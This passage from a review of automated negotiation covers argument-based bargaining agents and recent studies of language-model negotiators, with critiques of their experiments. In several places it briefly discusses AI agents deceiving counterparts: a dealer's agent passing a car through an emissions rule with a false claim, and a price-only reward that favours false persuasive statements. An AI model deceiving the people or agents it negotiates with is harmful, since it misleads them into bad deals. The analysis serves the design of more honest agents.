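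Fossey and colleagues took the formula for scores from this paper but kept the older rule for weights, the part that Tunalı and colleagues improved most. In *A Scalable Opponent Model Using Bayesian Learning for Automated Bilateral Multi-issue Negotiation*, Chang and Fujita (2023) make the broader criticism that most methods for learning preferences rely on strong assumptions about how the opponent concedes. Their Bayesian model relaxes these assumptions and was more accurate than leading alternatives in most of their tests.

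### Arguments check it

Once the agent has picked a package, it checks whether the package fits both sides' beliefs. This part adapts the method of Dimopoulos and colleagues, including control arguments and completions:

1. The agent looks in its own theory for one practical argument per value, such that a single extension contains them all.
2. It looks in its model of the opponent for arguments that support the same values and succeed together in every completion.
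3. If there are none, it searches for control arguments that would make such a combination succeed.
4. If that fails too, it tries another package with the same score, then lowers its target, stopping when the target falls below its reservation value.

The requirement that one extension contain all the arguments matters when issues depend on each other. Suppose the buyer's argument for green assumes that the factory builds the car to order, while the argument for delivery in one month assumes that the car is already in stock. The two arguments attack each other, so although each belongs to some extension, none contains both, and the green car in one month fails the check. It passes if the buyer's agent has a different argument for green, for example that the dealer's website lists a green car in stock. The weighted sum cannot represent this dependence because it scores each issue separately.

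The agent that receives the package checks the supporting arguments as in the earlier method, but also requires the package's score to reach its current target. If the score is too low, the receiver refuses without giving a reason, and the proposer has to learn the receiver's preferences from the receiver's next bid.

Dimopoulos and colleagues' agent deletes an offer that it cannot guarantee. Fossey and colleagues' agent returns to such a package later, since arguments exchanged in the meantime may have made it acceptable. This agent still offers a package only if the package succeeds in every completion, so it can miss deals as the earlier method can. Fossey and colleagues suggest that future work use probabilities, so the agent could offer packages that succeed in the most likely completions.

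Checking a package also takes more computation than checking a single issue. If each value in a three-issue package has three supporting arguments, there are 27 combinations of arguments, and the agent may have to repeat its search for control arguments with each one.

According to Fossey and colleagues, an agent's theory can represent ethical principles, social norms or laws, so the check can stop an agent from agreeing to something it should refuse. But the receiving agent still accepts control arguments without verifying them, so a dealer's agent could get a car past an emissions rule by falsely claiming that the rule has expired. To make a norm hold against a dishonest opponent, a designer would have to prevent incoming arguments from overriding it.

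### The experiment

Fossey and colleagues ran 100 negotiations with two issues and 100 with three, each issue having between three and five values. For comparison, they used Atlas3, an existing agent that bargains by utility alone, on both sides of the table. They chose it because their own agent uses the same concession formula. They then checked how many of Atlas3's deals were consistent with the beliefs that the generator had given the two sides. *Argument-based Multi-Issue Negotiation* reports these results, as percentages of all negotiations:

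| | Two issues | Three issues |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with arguments | 67% | 64% |
| Agreement with utilities only | 94% | 100% |
| Agreement with utilities only, and consistent with both sides' beliefs | 40% | 29% |

The gap between the first and last rows is 27 points with two issues and 35 with three. These gaps are four and five times their standard errors, too large to be chance. Of the deals that Atlas3 reached, 43% passed the check with two issues and 29% with three. These rates are close to the 42% and 27% expected if each value in a deal independently had a 65% chance of passing (0.65² and 0.65³). If the pattern continued, only about 12% of deals on five issues would pass. The agent that uses arguments does almost as well with three issues as with two, because it can look for another package when one fails.

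The comparison is nevertheless unfair to Atlas3, which had no access to the beliefs that Fossey and colleagues used to judge its deals and so was likely to make deals that conflicted with them. The experiment shows that beliefs like these rule out many deals that score well, but not that exchanging arguments solves the problem. Fossey and colleagues credit the gain to the exchange, which can turn a rejected argument into an accepted one, but some or all of it could come from the first step of the check, in which an agent avoids packages that conflict with its own beliefs.

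A fairer test would give the utility-only agent the same beliefs and let it refuse any package that conflicts with them, without giving a reason. Arguing would add only a few percentage points if this silent agent reached 60% agreement, but would account for the gain if the agent stayed near 40%. Designers can build a check for such conflicts into a bidding agent. *MINiDM* (Gheisari, Salas and colleagues, 2025) combines game-theoretic bidding with formal policy languages for negotiations over data sharing, and reports that this produces more and fairer agreements than existing protocols do.

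The test would also need one standard for all deals. An agent that argues may change its opponent's beliefs before the deal, and Fossey and colleagues judge the result by the changed beliefs, whereas Atlas3's deals had to fit the original beliefs. Amgoud and Vesic's standard, which is what each agent would accept if it knew every argument that either agent had, would apply equally to both kinds of deal. It would also expose any deal that depended on an agent withholding a relevant fact.

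It is also unclear how close 67% is to the best possible result, since some of the generated negotiations may have had no package that suited both sides. Two or three issues with three to five values each give between 9 and 125 packages, so a program could check every one and count the negotiations in which a deal was possible. It could also record how much each side gained. Fossey and colleagues report only whether the agents agreed, although they added utilities to find trades that benefit both sides.

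The percentages also have limited meaning outside the experiment because it used only one baseline and randomly generated beliefs. In Dimopoulos and colleagues' simulations, the agreement rate depended heavily on how many attacks the generator put into each theory, and the same is probably true here. Theories taken from real buyers and dealers would make a better test. They could come from the platform Fossey and colleagues hope to build, where people would describe their preferences and arguments in ordinary language.

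## Language models that argue and negotiate

The agents in the earlier sections work from a list, written in advance, of arguments and the attacks between them. Language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word, have no such list. They can make a new argument or reword an old one at any time, so they cannot check every possible future of a debate, as the stability test requires. Before anyone can apply Dung's definitions, a program has to identify the arguments in the agents' ordinary sentences and determine which arguments attack which others.

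### From a transcript to a graph

Cheng, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ArgRE*, apply Dung's theory to the design of software. Five language-model agents each speak for one concern: safety, speed, energy use, security and privacy, or ethics and legal compliance. Each agent writes its own requirements for a planned program, and pairs of agents argue over the ones that clash, for up to three rounds. A further call to a language model then picks out the proposals, the critiques and the refinements (revised proposals that answer a critique) from the transcript. Fixed rules supply the attacks:

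- A critique attacks the proposal it rejects.
- A refinement attacks the earlier proposal it replaces.
- A refinement attacks the critique it answers.

The program computes an extension of this graph and keeps the accepted proposals and refinements as the final requirements. It leaves out accepted critiques because objections can't be implemented.

In the main example, the agents for safety and efficiency discuss how long a self-driving car may take to combine the data from its sensors:

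| Argument | Content | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Safety 1 | Allow 500 milliseconds, so that the car can check the data twice | none |
| Efficiency 1 | The car has only 30 milliseconds to plan each step | Safety 1 |
| Safety 2 | Use a 30-millisecond check in 95% of cases and a 500-millisecond check for anomalies | Safety 1, Efficiency 1 |
| Efficiency 2 | The slow check must run in the background, the fast one must cover 99% of cases, and the car needs a fallback | Safety 2 |
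| Safety 3 | A design that meets all these conditions | Safety 2, Efficiency 2 |
| Efficiency 3 | Accept that design | Efficiency 1 |

Nothing attacks Safety 3 or Efficiency 3, so both belong to the grounded extension. Safety 3 defeats Safety 2, and Efficiency 3 defeats Efficiency 1. Both attackers of Safety 1 are therefore defeated, so the original 500-millisecond limit is accepted alongside the design that replaced it. Cheng and colleagues' diagram of the graph leaves Safety 1 out of the extension, but their calculation includes it, which is correct for these attacks. They interpret Safety 1 as the original intention behind the final design and merge the two in a later step.

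The last attack in the table is doubtful, but it brings back Safety 1, a requirement that had been abandoned. It does not follow from the three rules, and Cheng and colleagues label it as a language model's judgement. Without it, the only attacker of Efficiency 1 is Safety 2, which Safety 3 defeats, so Efficiency 1 is accepted and keeps Safety 1 out.

The rules also treat replacing a proposal as refuting it. In Dung's theory, defeating an argument helps whatever that argument attacked, so a third draft of a proposal can wrongly bring back the first by defeating the second. The program could avoid this by letting each refinement attack all earlier versions instead of only the latest.

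### What the graph adds

Cheng and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, running it three times on each of five projects, including a self-driving car, a cash machine and a bookkeeping program. An average graph had 20 arguments and nine attacks. About 85% of the attacks were critiques of proposals. Only 6% were refinements answering a critique, or roughly one for every two runs, so most of these debates included little defence of arguments against attack.

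Without the graph, a language model merged the agents' positions according to fixed priorities. Three raters scored how well each version justified 21 requirements, on a scale from 1 to 5, and gave the graph version 4.32 and the merged version 3.07. But they saw the graph and a record of each decision for the first version, and only a list of requirements for the second. The scores show that some explanation is better than none. To test whether Dung's rules help, the raters would also have to see a plain summary of the same discussion.

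The program could reconstruct the full history of only 41% of accepted requirements. The share was highest for the bookkeeping program (72%), which had three attacks on average, and lowest for the self-driving car (19%), which had twelve. The final requirements covered 85% of the applicable clauses in safety and security standards, compared with 98% without the graph, and each run took 140 seconds instead of 55. Cheng and colleagues attribute most of the lost coverage to proposals that later versions replaced. Unanswered critiques may also have contributed, since one is enough to remove a proposal.

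Pairs of agents never produced circular attacks, so the grounded and preferred extensions were the same. In a second experiment, agents from different pairs criticised each other's accepted proposals, which created mutual attacks and shrank the grounded extension from 12.4 to 9.6 arguments on average. In the self-driving car project, the grounded extension excluded both a fast design and a conflicting limit on power use, leaving the choice to a human. It excludes all three cars in the earlier example for the same reason.

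With preferred extensions, the program picked the fast design because it chooses the extension whose arguments have the highest total weight. In this project, a safety argument had a weight of 0.3 and any other argument had a weight of 0.175, so two arguments about efficiency outweigh one about safety, 0.35 to 0.3. A self-interested negotiator would therefore have reason to split one argument into several to gain influence.

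A human can also correct the graph by deleting an attack, and the program then recomputes the result in under a second. This would fix the sensor example if the human noticed the doubtful attack.

### Debates under formal rules

A program can also make language models follow formal rules while they talk. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) describes a debating platform that Robinson, Williams and colleagues built on the rules for persuasion Henry Prakken set out in 2006. A speaker can claim something, ask why, give a reason, ask a question, concede a point or retract one. The platform records what each speaker is committed to. A speaker loses by conceding the opponent's opening claim or retracting its own, and a debate with no loser after 40 turns is a draw.

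Thirteen students and nine language-model agents held 192 debates about government intervention in Britain. The agents used GPT-4o, Grok 3 or Mistral Medium, either alone, as a team of specialised sub-agents, or as a team with a database of earlier political arguments. Robinson and colleagues ranked the debaters by their results, and separately by how persuasive 3,234 people found short excerpts from the debates.

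Readers ranked all nine language-model agents above every student for persuasiveness. In the ranking by results, a student came first and students took five of the top ten places (the paper's text gives six, but its ranking lists five). The two agents that readers found most persuasive, both teams with a database, came 13th and 14th by results. The two rankings disagreed on 38% of all pairs of debaters, compared with about half for unrelated rankings.

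Robinson and colleagues call this a gap between sounding persuasive and arguing well. Their evidence on how well the agents argue is weak, because each agent judges for itself whether it has conceded or retracted its claim. No program computes which arguments survive, so an agent that never gives in cannot lose, even if its arguments are bad. The results may therefore reflect stubbornness as much as logic. The students filled 60 places in the debates, so each student's rank rests on only about five debates.

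The platform also makes mistakes when it sorts sentences into moves. On a test set of 60 sentences, the three models scored between 0.60 and 0.62 out of 1 on a measure that averages accuracy over the six moves. They often confused requests for reasons with ordinary questions. When the researchers removed requests for reasons from the test, the best model's score rose to between 0.76 and 0.78. Such mistakes matter in a formal debate because the type of move determines which replies the rules allow.

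### Working out what the other side wants

An agent can learn its partner's priorities from conversation as well as from bids. *ASTRA* (Kwon, Hae and colleagues, 2025) presents a language-model agent that negotiates over how to divide camping supplies. Early on, the agent asks its partner what matters most, and if the answer is unclear, it assumes that the partner's priorities are the opposite of its own. It later revises this model if the partner's behavior contradicts it, for example if the partner rejects an offer and then proposes one that, according to the model, is worth less to the partner.

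The agent also classifies each new bid as greedier than the last, more generous or unchanged. It leaves the arithmetic to a linear-programming solver, a standard tool for finding the best values under a set of constraints. The solver maximises

own points + (1 − λ) × partner's points

without exceeding a cap on the agent's own points. With λ = 0.9, a partner's point counts for a tenth of the agent's own, and with λ = 0.3 it counts for seven tenths. The agent chose values near 0.9 for greedy partners and near 0.3 for generous ones. It then rates the resulting offers by how likely the partner seems to accept them and how well they fit a negotiating tactic.

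Kwon and colleagues ran 100 negotiations in each condition, mostly with GPT-4o on both sides:

| Agent | Partner | Agent's points per deal | Partner's points per deal | Agent walked away | Agent's points, all negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the optimiser | ordinary | 20.75 | 16.83 | 4% | 20.12 |
| With the optimiser | ordinary | 24.31 | 14.50 | 16% | 21.22 |
| With the optimiser | told to be fair | 25.24 | 13.92 | 35% | 18.16 |
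| With the optimiser | told to be greedy | 24.33 | 16.20 | 85% | 7.90 |

With an ordinary partner, the optimiser gained 3.6 points per deal but only 1.1 points per negotiation, because the agent walked away more often. It left when its partner had not conceded for three turns, or had twice offered less than the agent would get without a deal. The averages imply that an agent gets 5 points when there is no deal. Against a greedy partner, the agent would therefore have done as well by accepting 8 points every time. Kwon and colleagues defend walking away as good for an agent's reputation and later negotiations, but the simulated agents had no later negotiations.

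*Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) combines the opponent's messages with Bayesian learning, the method from the first section that starts with several hypotheses about an opponent. A language model reduces each message to a target and an attitude, such as "prefers early delivery" or "cares about price". The program then calculates how likely that statement would be under each hypothesis. If an opponent says that issue x is important, the likelihood is the weight of x under the hypothesis, divided by the sum of all the weights. The program multiplies this by the likelihood of the opponent's latest offer and by the hypothesis's previous probability.

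For example, a buyer's agent may think a dealer is equally likely to put a weight of 0.3 or 0.6 on delivery. If a dealer with a weight of 0.6 is twice as likely to say that delivery is important, hearing this raises the probability of 0.6 from 1/2 to 2/3. An offer that is 1.5 times as likely from a dealer with that weight then raises it to 3/4.

The researchers tested the method with GPT-4.1 on a negotiation between six parties over a sports facility. Of the 720 possible deals, three suited all six parties, and another 18 suited five of them, including the two with a veto. In the table, every party uses the method named, and the results are averages over 500 runs. The last column is the average squared error in the lead party's estimates of the others' scores.

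| Method | All six satisfied | At least five satisfied | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explicit opponent model | 37% | 76% | none |
| Language model guesses the scores | 32% | 69% | 163 |
| Bayesian learning from offers | 56% | 92% | 189 |
| Bayesian learning from offers and talk | 62% | 89% | 159 |

Most of the gain comes from Bayesian learning. Adding talk raised the share of full agreements by six points, about twice the standard error, and lowered the share of deals that satisfied at least five parties by three points. When only the lead party used the method, adding talk barely changed the share of full agreements (46% against 45%). Accuracy doesn't explain the ranking of the methods, since the language model's direct guesses were nearly as accurate as the combined method's but led to half as many full agreements.

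Konishi and colleagues assume that the parties' statements are broadly true. If the dealer in the example cares little about delivery, one false statement moves the buyer's agent's estimate from 1/2 to 2/3, in the wrong direction. Three such statements move it to 8/9, because the formula treats each one as new evidence. Konishi and colleagues suggest giving less weight to a speaker whose words and offers don't match. ASTRA checks for contradictions in a similar way, but a partner whose offers match its false statements would pass both tests.

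### Knowing without gaining

An accurate opponent model is useful only if the agent then makes better offers. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving some agents an opponent model. A buyer and a seller, both Qwen3-235B, negotiated a car contract with ten terms, including price, delivery, colour and warranty. Each had randomly drawn weights for these terms. An informed agent also received a list that sorted the other side's preferences into critical, important and flexible. Its instructions explained how to exploit the list, for example by never conceding something the other side valued without getting something in return.

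There were 100 negotiations in each condition. A score of 0 corresponds to the worst contract in an agent's range and 1 to its ideal. The scores are averages over the negotiations that ended in a deal:

| Who had the list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

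Giving the list to the buyer changed almost nothing. Giving it to the seller raised the buyer's score by more than three standard errors and lowered the seller's by a little under two. The results are worse when failed negotiations are included, because in this experiment any contract within both sides' ranges is better for both than no deal. If a failure counts as 0, the seller's average falls from 0.39 to 0.31 when only the seller has the list, and the buyer's stays at about 0.56.

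The informed agents did understand the list. Cosentino and colleagues used a language model to extract each agent's beliefs about the other side from its written reasoning. They counted a belief as correct if it named one of the other side's five most important preferences and the right direction. Informed buyers scored above 0.7 by the middle of the negotiation, though this was partly a test of reading, since the list was in their instructions on every turn. Agents without the list also did better than chance, so they must have inferred some preferences from the conversation.

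To see where the advantage went, the researchers compared consecutive offers by the same agent. They measured its concession by adding up the changes in the direction it believes the other side wants. They measured its own gain by averaging the changes on its top priorities, counting a change as positive if it helps the agent. Suppose a seller cares most about a high price and late delivery, and believes the buyer wants the opposite. It lowers the price by 0.2 of its range and delays delivery by 0.1. The concession is 0.2, since the delay doesn't count as a move toward the buyer, and the seller's own gain is (−0.2 + 0.1)/2 = −0.05.

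An agent that trades well should gain something whenever it concedes. On turns when an agent conceded, its average gain was close to zero or negative in most conditions, and the gain tended to be lowest for the side that had the list. Sellers generally moved towards what they thought the buyer wanted, while buyers moved away from what they thought the seller wanted. When the two preferred different options for the model, interior, warranty or service package, the buyer got its choice 63% to 91% of the time. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior did not get a higher price in return; the difference averaged less than $1,000.

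The final price depended much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The agents were instructed that making a deal was important and that they should consider accepting reasonable offers, which may have added to the problem. Both sides had the same instructions, however, so these do not explain why sellers gave away more than buyers.

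### Planning one trade at a time

Cosentino and colleagues then tried to make the agents trade concessions. Before each offer, an agent had to name something to concede, something to demand in return, and the resulting package. In one negotiation, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance for an old car. The seller then offered free accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Each proposal was a sensible trade, but the seller's cancelled the higher allowance the buyer had asked for. Similarly, in the study by Pasquier and colleagues, one agent could change its plan while the other did not.

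The template did not make the deals more efficient. When both agents had the list, the average distance to the nearest deal that neither side could improve without hurting the other was 0.053 without the template and 0.058 with it. The share of failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%. That rise may be due to chance, because the condition with no list and no template had a failure rate of 13% in one experiment and 5% in the other.

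The lists did make deals more efficient. The distance was 0.084 without them, and the two sides' combined score rose from 1.096 to 1.148 when both had the list. Knowing the other side's priorities therefore helped the pair but not the agent that had the knowledge.

The main result also held for DeepSeek-R1. Giving the list to the seller raised the buyer's score by 0.070, almost the same as before. This time, though, buyers were about as accommodating as sellers. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may bargain better.

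### Newer models against a known opponent

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 language models, including several from 2026, on a benchmark called TERMS-Bench. Each model negotiates only a price with a simulated opponent, for up to ten rounds. The opponent has a secret price limit, a degree of urgency and an attitude (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). Fixed probability rules determine its prices, and a language model only puts its decisions into words. Because the researchers know these rules, they can calculate how well a negotiator could do against it.

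They measured what share of the surplus each agent won. If a seller would accept $20,000 and a buyer would pay $24,000, a buyer who pays $21,000 wins 75% of it. Each model negotiated 1,800 times. The table shows the share of possible deals that a model made, its share of the surplus (counting a missed deal as 0), and the error in its estimate of the opponent's secrets:

| Agent | Deals made | Share of surplus | Error |
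|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69% | 0.222 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 64% | 0.271 |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 60% | 0.212 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52% | 0.247 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 19% | 0.251 |
| Rule: concede 30% of the remaining distance each time | 99.9% | 39% | none |

Nearly all the models closed nearly every possible deal, so the agreement rate, which the simulations in earlier sections relied on, hardly separates them. Grok 4.20 made the most accurate estimates but won less than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made the least accurate. GPT-4o-mini did worse than a rule that ignores its opponent. When no price suited both sides, the models almost never made a deal.

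Zhang and colleagues then helped some of the models in two stages. They first gave a model the correct probabilities for the opponent's secrets, based on everything the opponent had done so far. They then told it the secrets themselves. The next table shows how much of the gap to the calculated best strategy each stage closed:

| Agent | Correct probabilities | Then the secrets themselves | Gap that remained |
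|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

The probabilities helped little, but the secrets let Claude Opus 4.7 outperform the calculated strategy, which is only approximate. GPT-4o-mini could not use the secrets. So the strongest models can exploit a fact about their opponent but are much worse at using probabilities. Opponent models normally supply probabilities, as do the methods for choosing arguments under uncertainty in the earlier sections.

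This seems to contradict the car experiment, where informed sellers gained nothing, but the tasks differ. In TERMS-Bench, a buyer that knows the lowest price a seller will accept has one number to insist on. In the car experiment, a seller with a list of the buyer's priorities still has to find a good trade among ten terms. TERMS-Bench also used newer models, so the two studies don't show which difference matters more.

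### Training a model to bargain

Instead of telling a model how to negotiate, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained one by trial and error. Their buyer, a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters, bargained with another copy of the same model over 802 products from Amazon. After a deal, it received the reward

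R = (budget − price) / |budget − seller's cost|

If the buyer's budget is $50 and the seller's cost is $30, a price of $35 earns the buyer a reward of 0.75. Ending without a deal earns 0, and offering more than the budget earns −1. If the cost is above the budget, any deal earns a negative reward, so the buyer learns to walk away. A program stopped the seller from selling below cost, which kept the buyer from profiting from the seller's mistakes.

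Before training, the buyer opened with offers close to its budget. In the first 12 rounds of training, it learned to start much lower. It went too far, and many negotiations between rounds 12 and 20 ended in deadlock. Its results then improved again up to round 60, as it learned when to concede and how to persuade the seller. Liu and colleagues report that the trained buyer won a larger share of the surplus than leading models more than ten times its size. It also did well against hostile sellers and against stronger sellers it had not met in training.

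Training on whole negotiations therefore achieved something that the trade template, which covered one offer at a time, did not. But the buyer learned to haggle only over a single price, where every dollar it gains is a dollar the seller loses. To negotiate a contract with many terms, an agent would also have to learn from its reward which concessions matter little to one side and a lot to the other.

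### Agents that act for people

An agent that bargains for a person needs a model of its owner as well as its opponent. In Anthropic's Project Swap (September 2026), agents matched their owner's ranking on 61% of pairs, where guessing would match about half. The choice of model mattered more than the instructions. Such ranking errors would undermine a goal switch. An agent that gives up on the petrol car has to know whether its owner prefers the hybrid or the electric car, and at this rate it would choose the wrong one about four times in ten. The agent could ask its owner. Kwon and colleagues suggest having ASTRA recommend offers and a human negotiator decide.

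A person also needs an agent that the other side can't talk into a bad deal. If a dealer's agent shows that a recalled car has been repaired, it gives the buyer a reason that would still count if the buyer knew everything else. Other persuasion only applies pressure, by repeating a claim, naming an extreme first price or adopting a friendly or threatening tone. Amgoud and Vesic's standard distinguishes the two by whether the buyer would accept the same offer after hearing every argument that either side has.

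Language models respond to pressure. In the car experiment, the first price influenced the agents more than their own priorities did. TERMS-Bench tested the effect of tone by using opponents whose messages could reveal their attitude but never changed their prices. All 13 models won less of the surplus, by 1 to 6 percentage points, when the messages gave useful hints about the opponent's attitude than when they gave almost none. Zhang and colleagues found that warm messages made models concede too much, and most models did worst against an opponent that used threats and pressure.

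The reward that Liu and colleagues used depends only on the price, so a true reason and a false one that lower the price equally get the same reward. A developer who wanted a buyer that only informs would need a way to detect and penalise false statements. A hard budget limit protects the other side only partly. It rules out deals that are worse than no deal, but in the example above it would allow any price between $30 and $50.

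An agent that accepted offers by computing the extensions of an argument graph would have some protection against pressure, because repeating an argument or changing its tone doesn't change the graph. The Bayesian method, by contrast, counts a repeated statement as new evidence. The graph method still needs a language model to translate the conversation into a graph, and the model can mistake a repetition for a new argument or add an attack that nobody made. The graph also doesn't show whether a new claim is true, so in a negotiation between strangers, a program would have to check the claims that decide the outcome before the agent could safely accept an offer.
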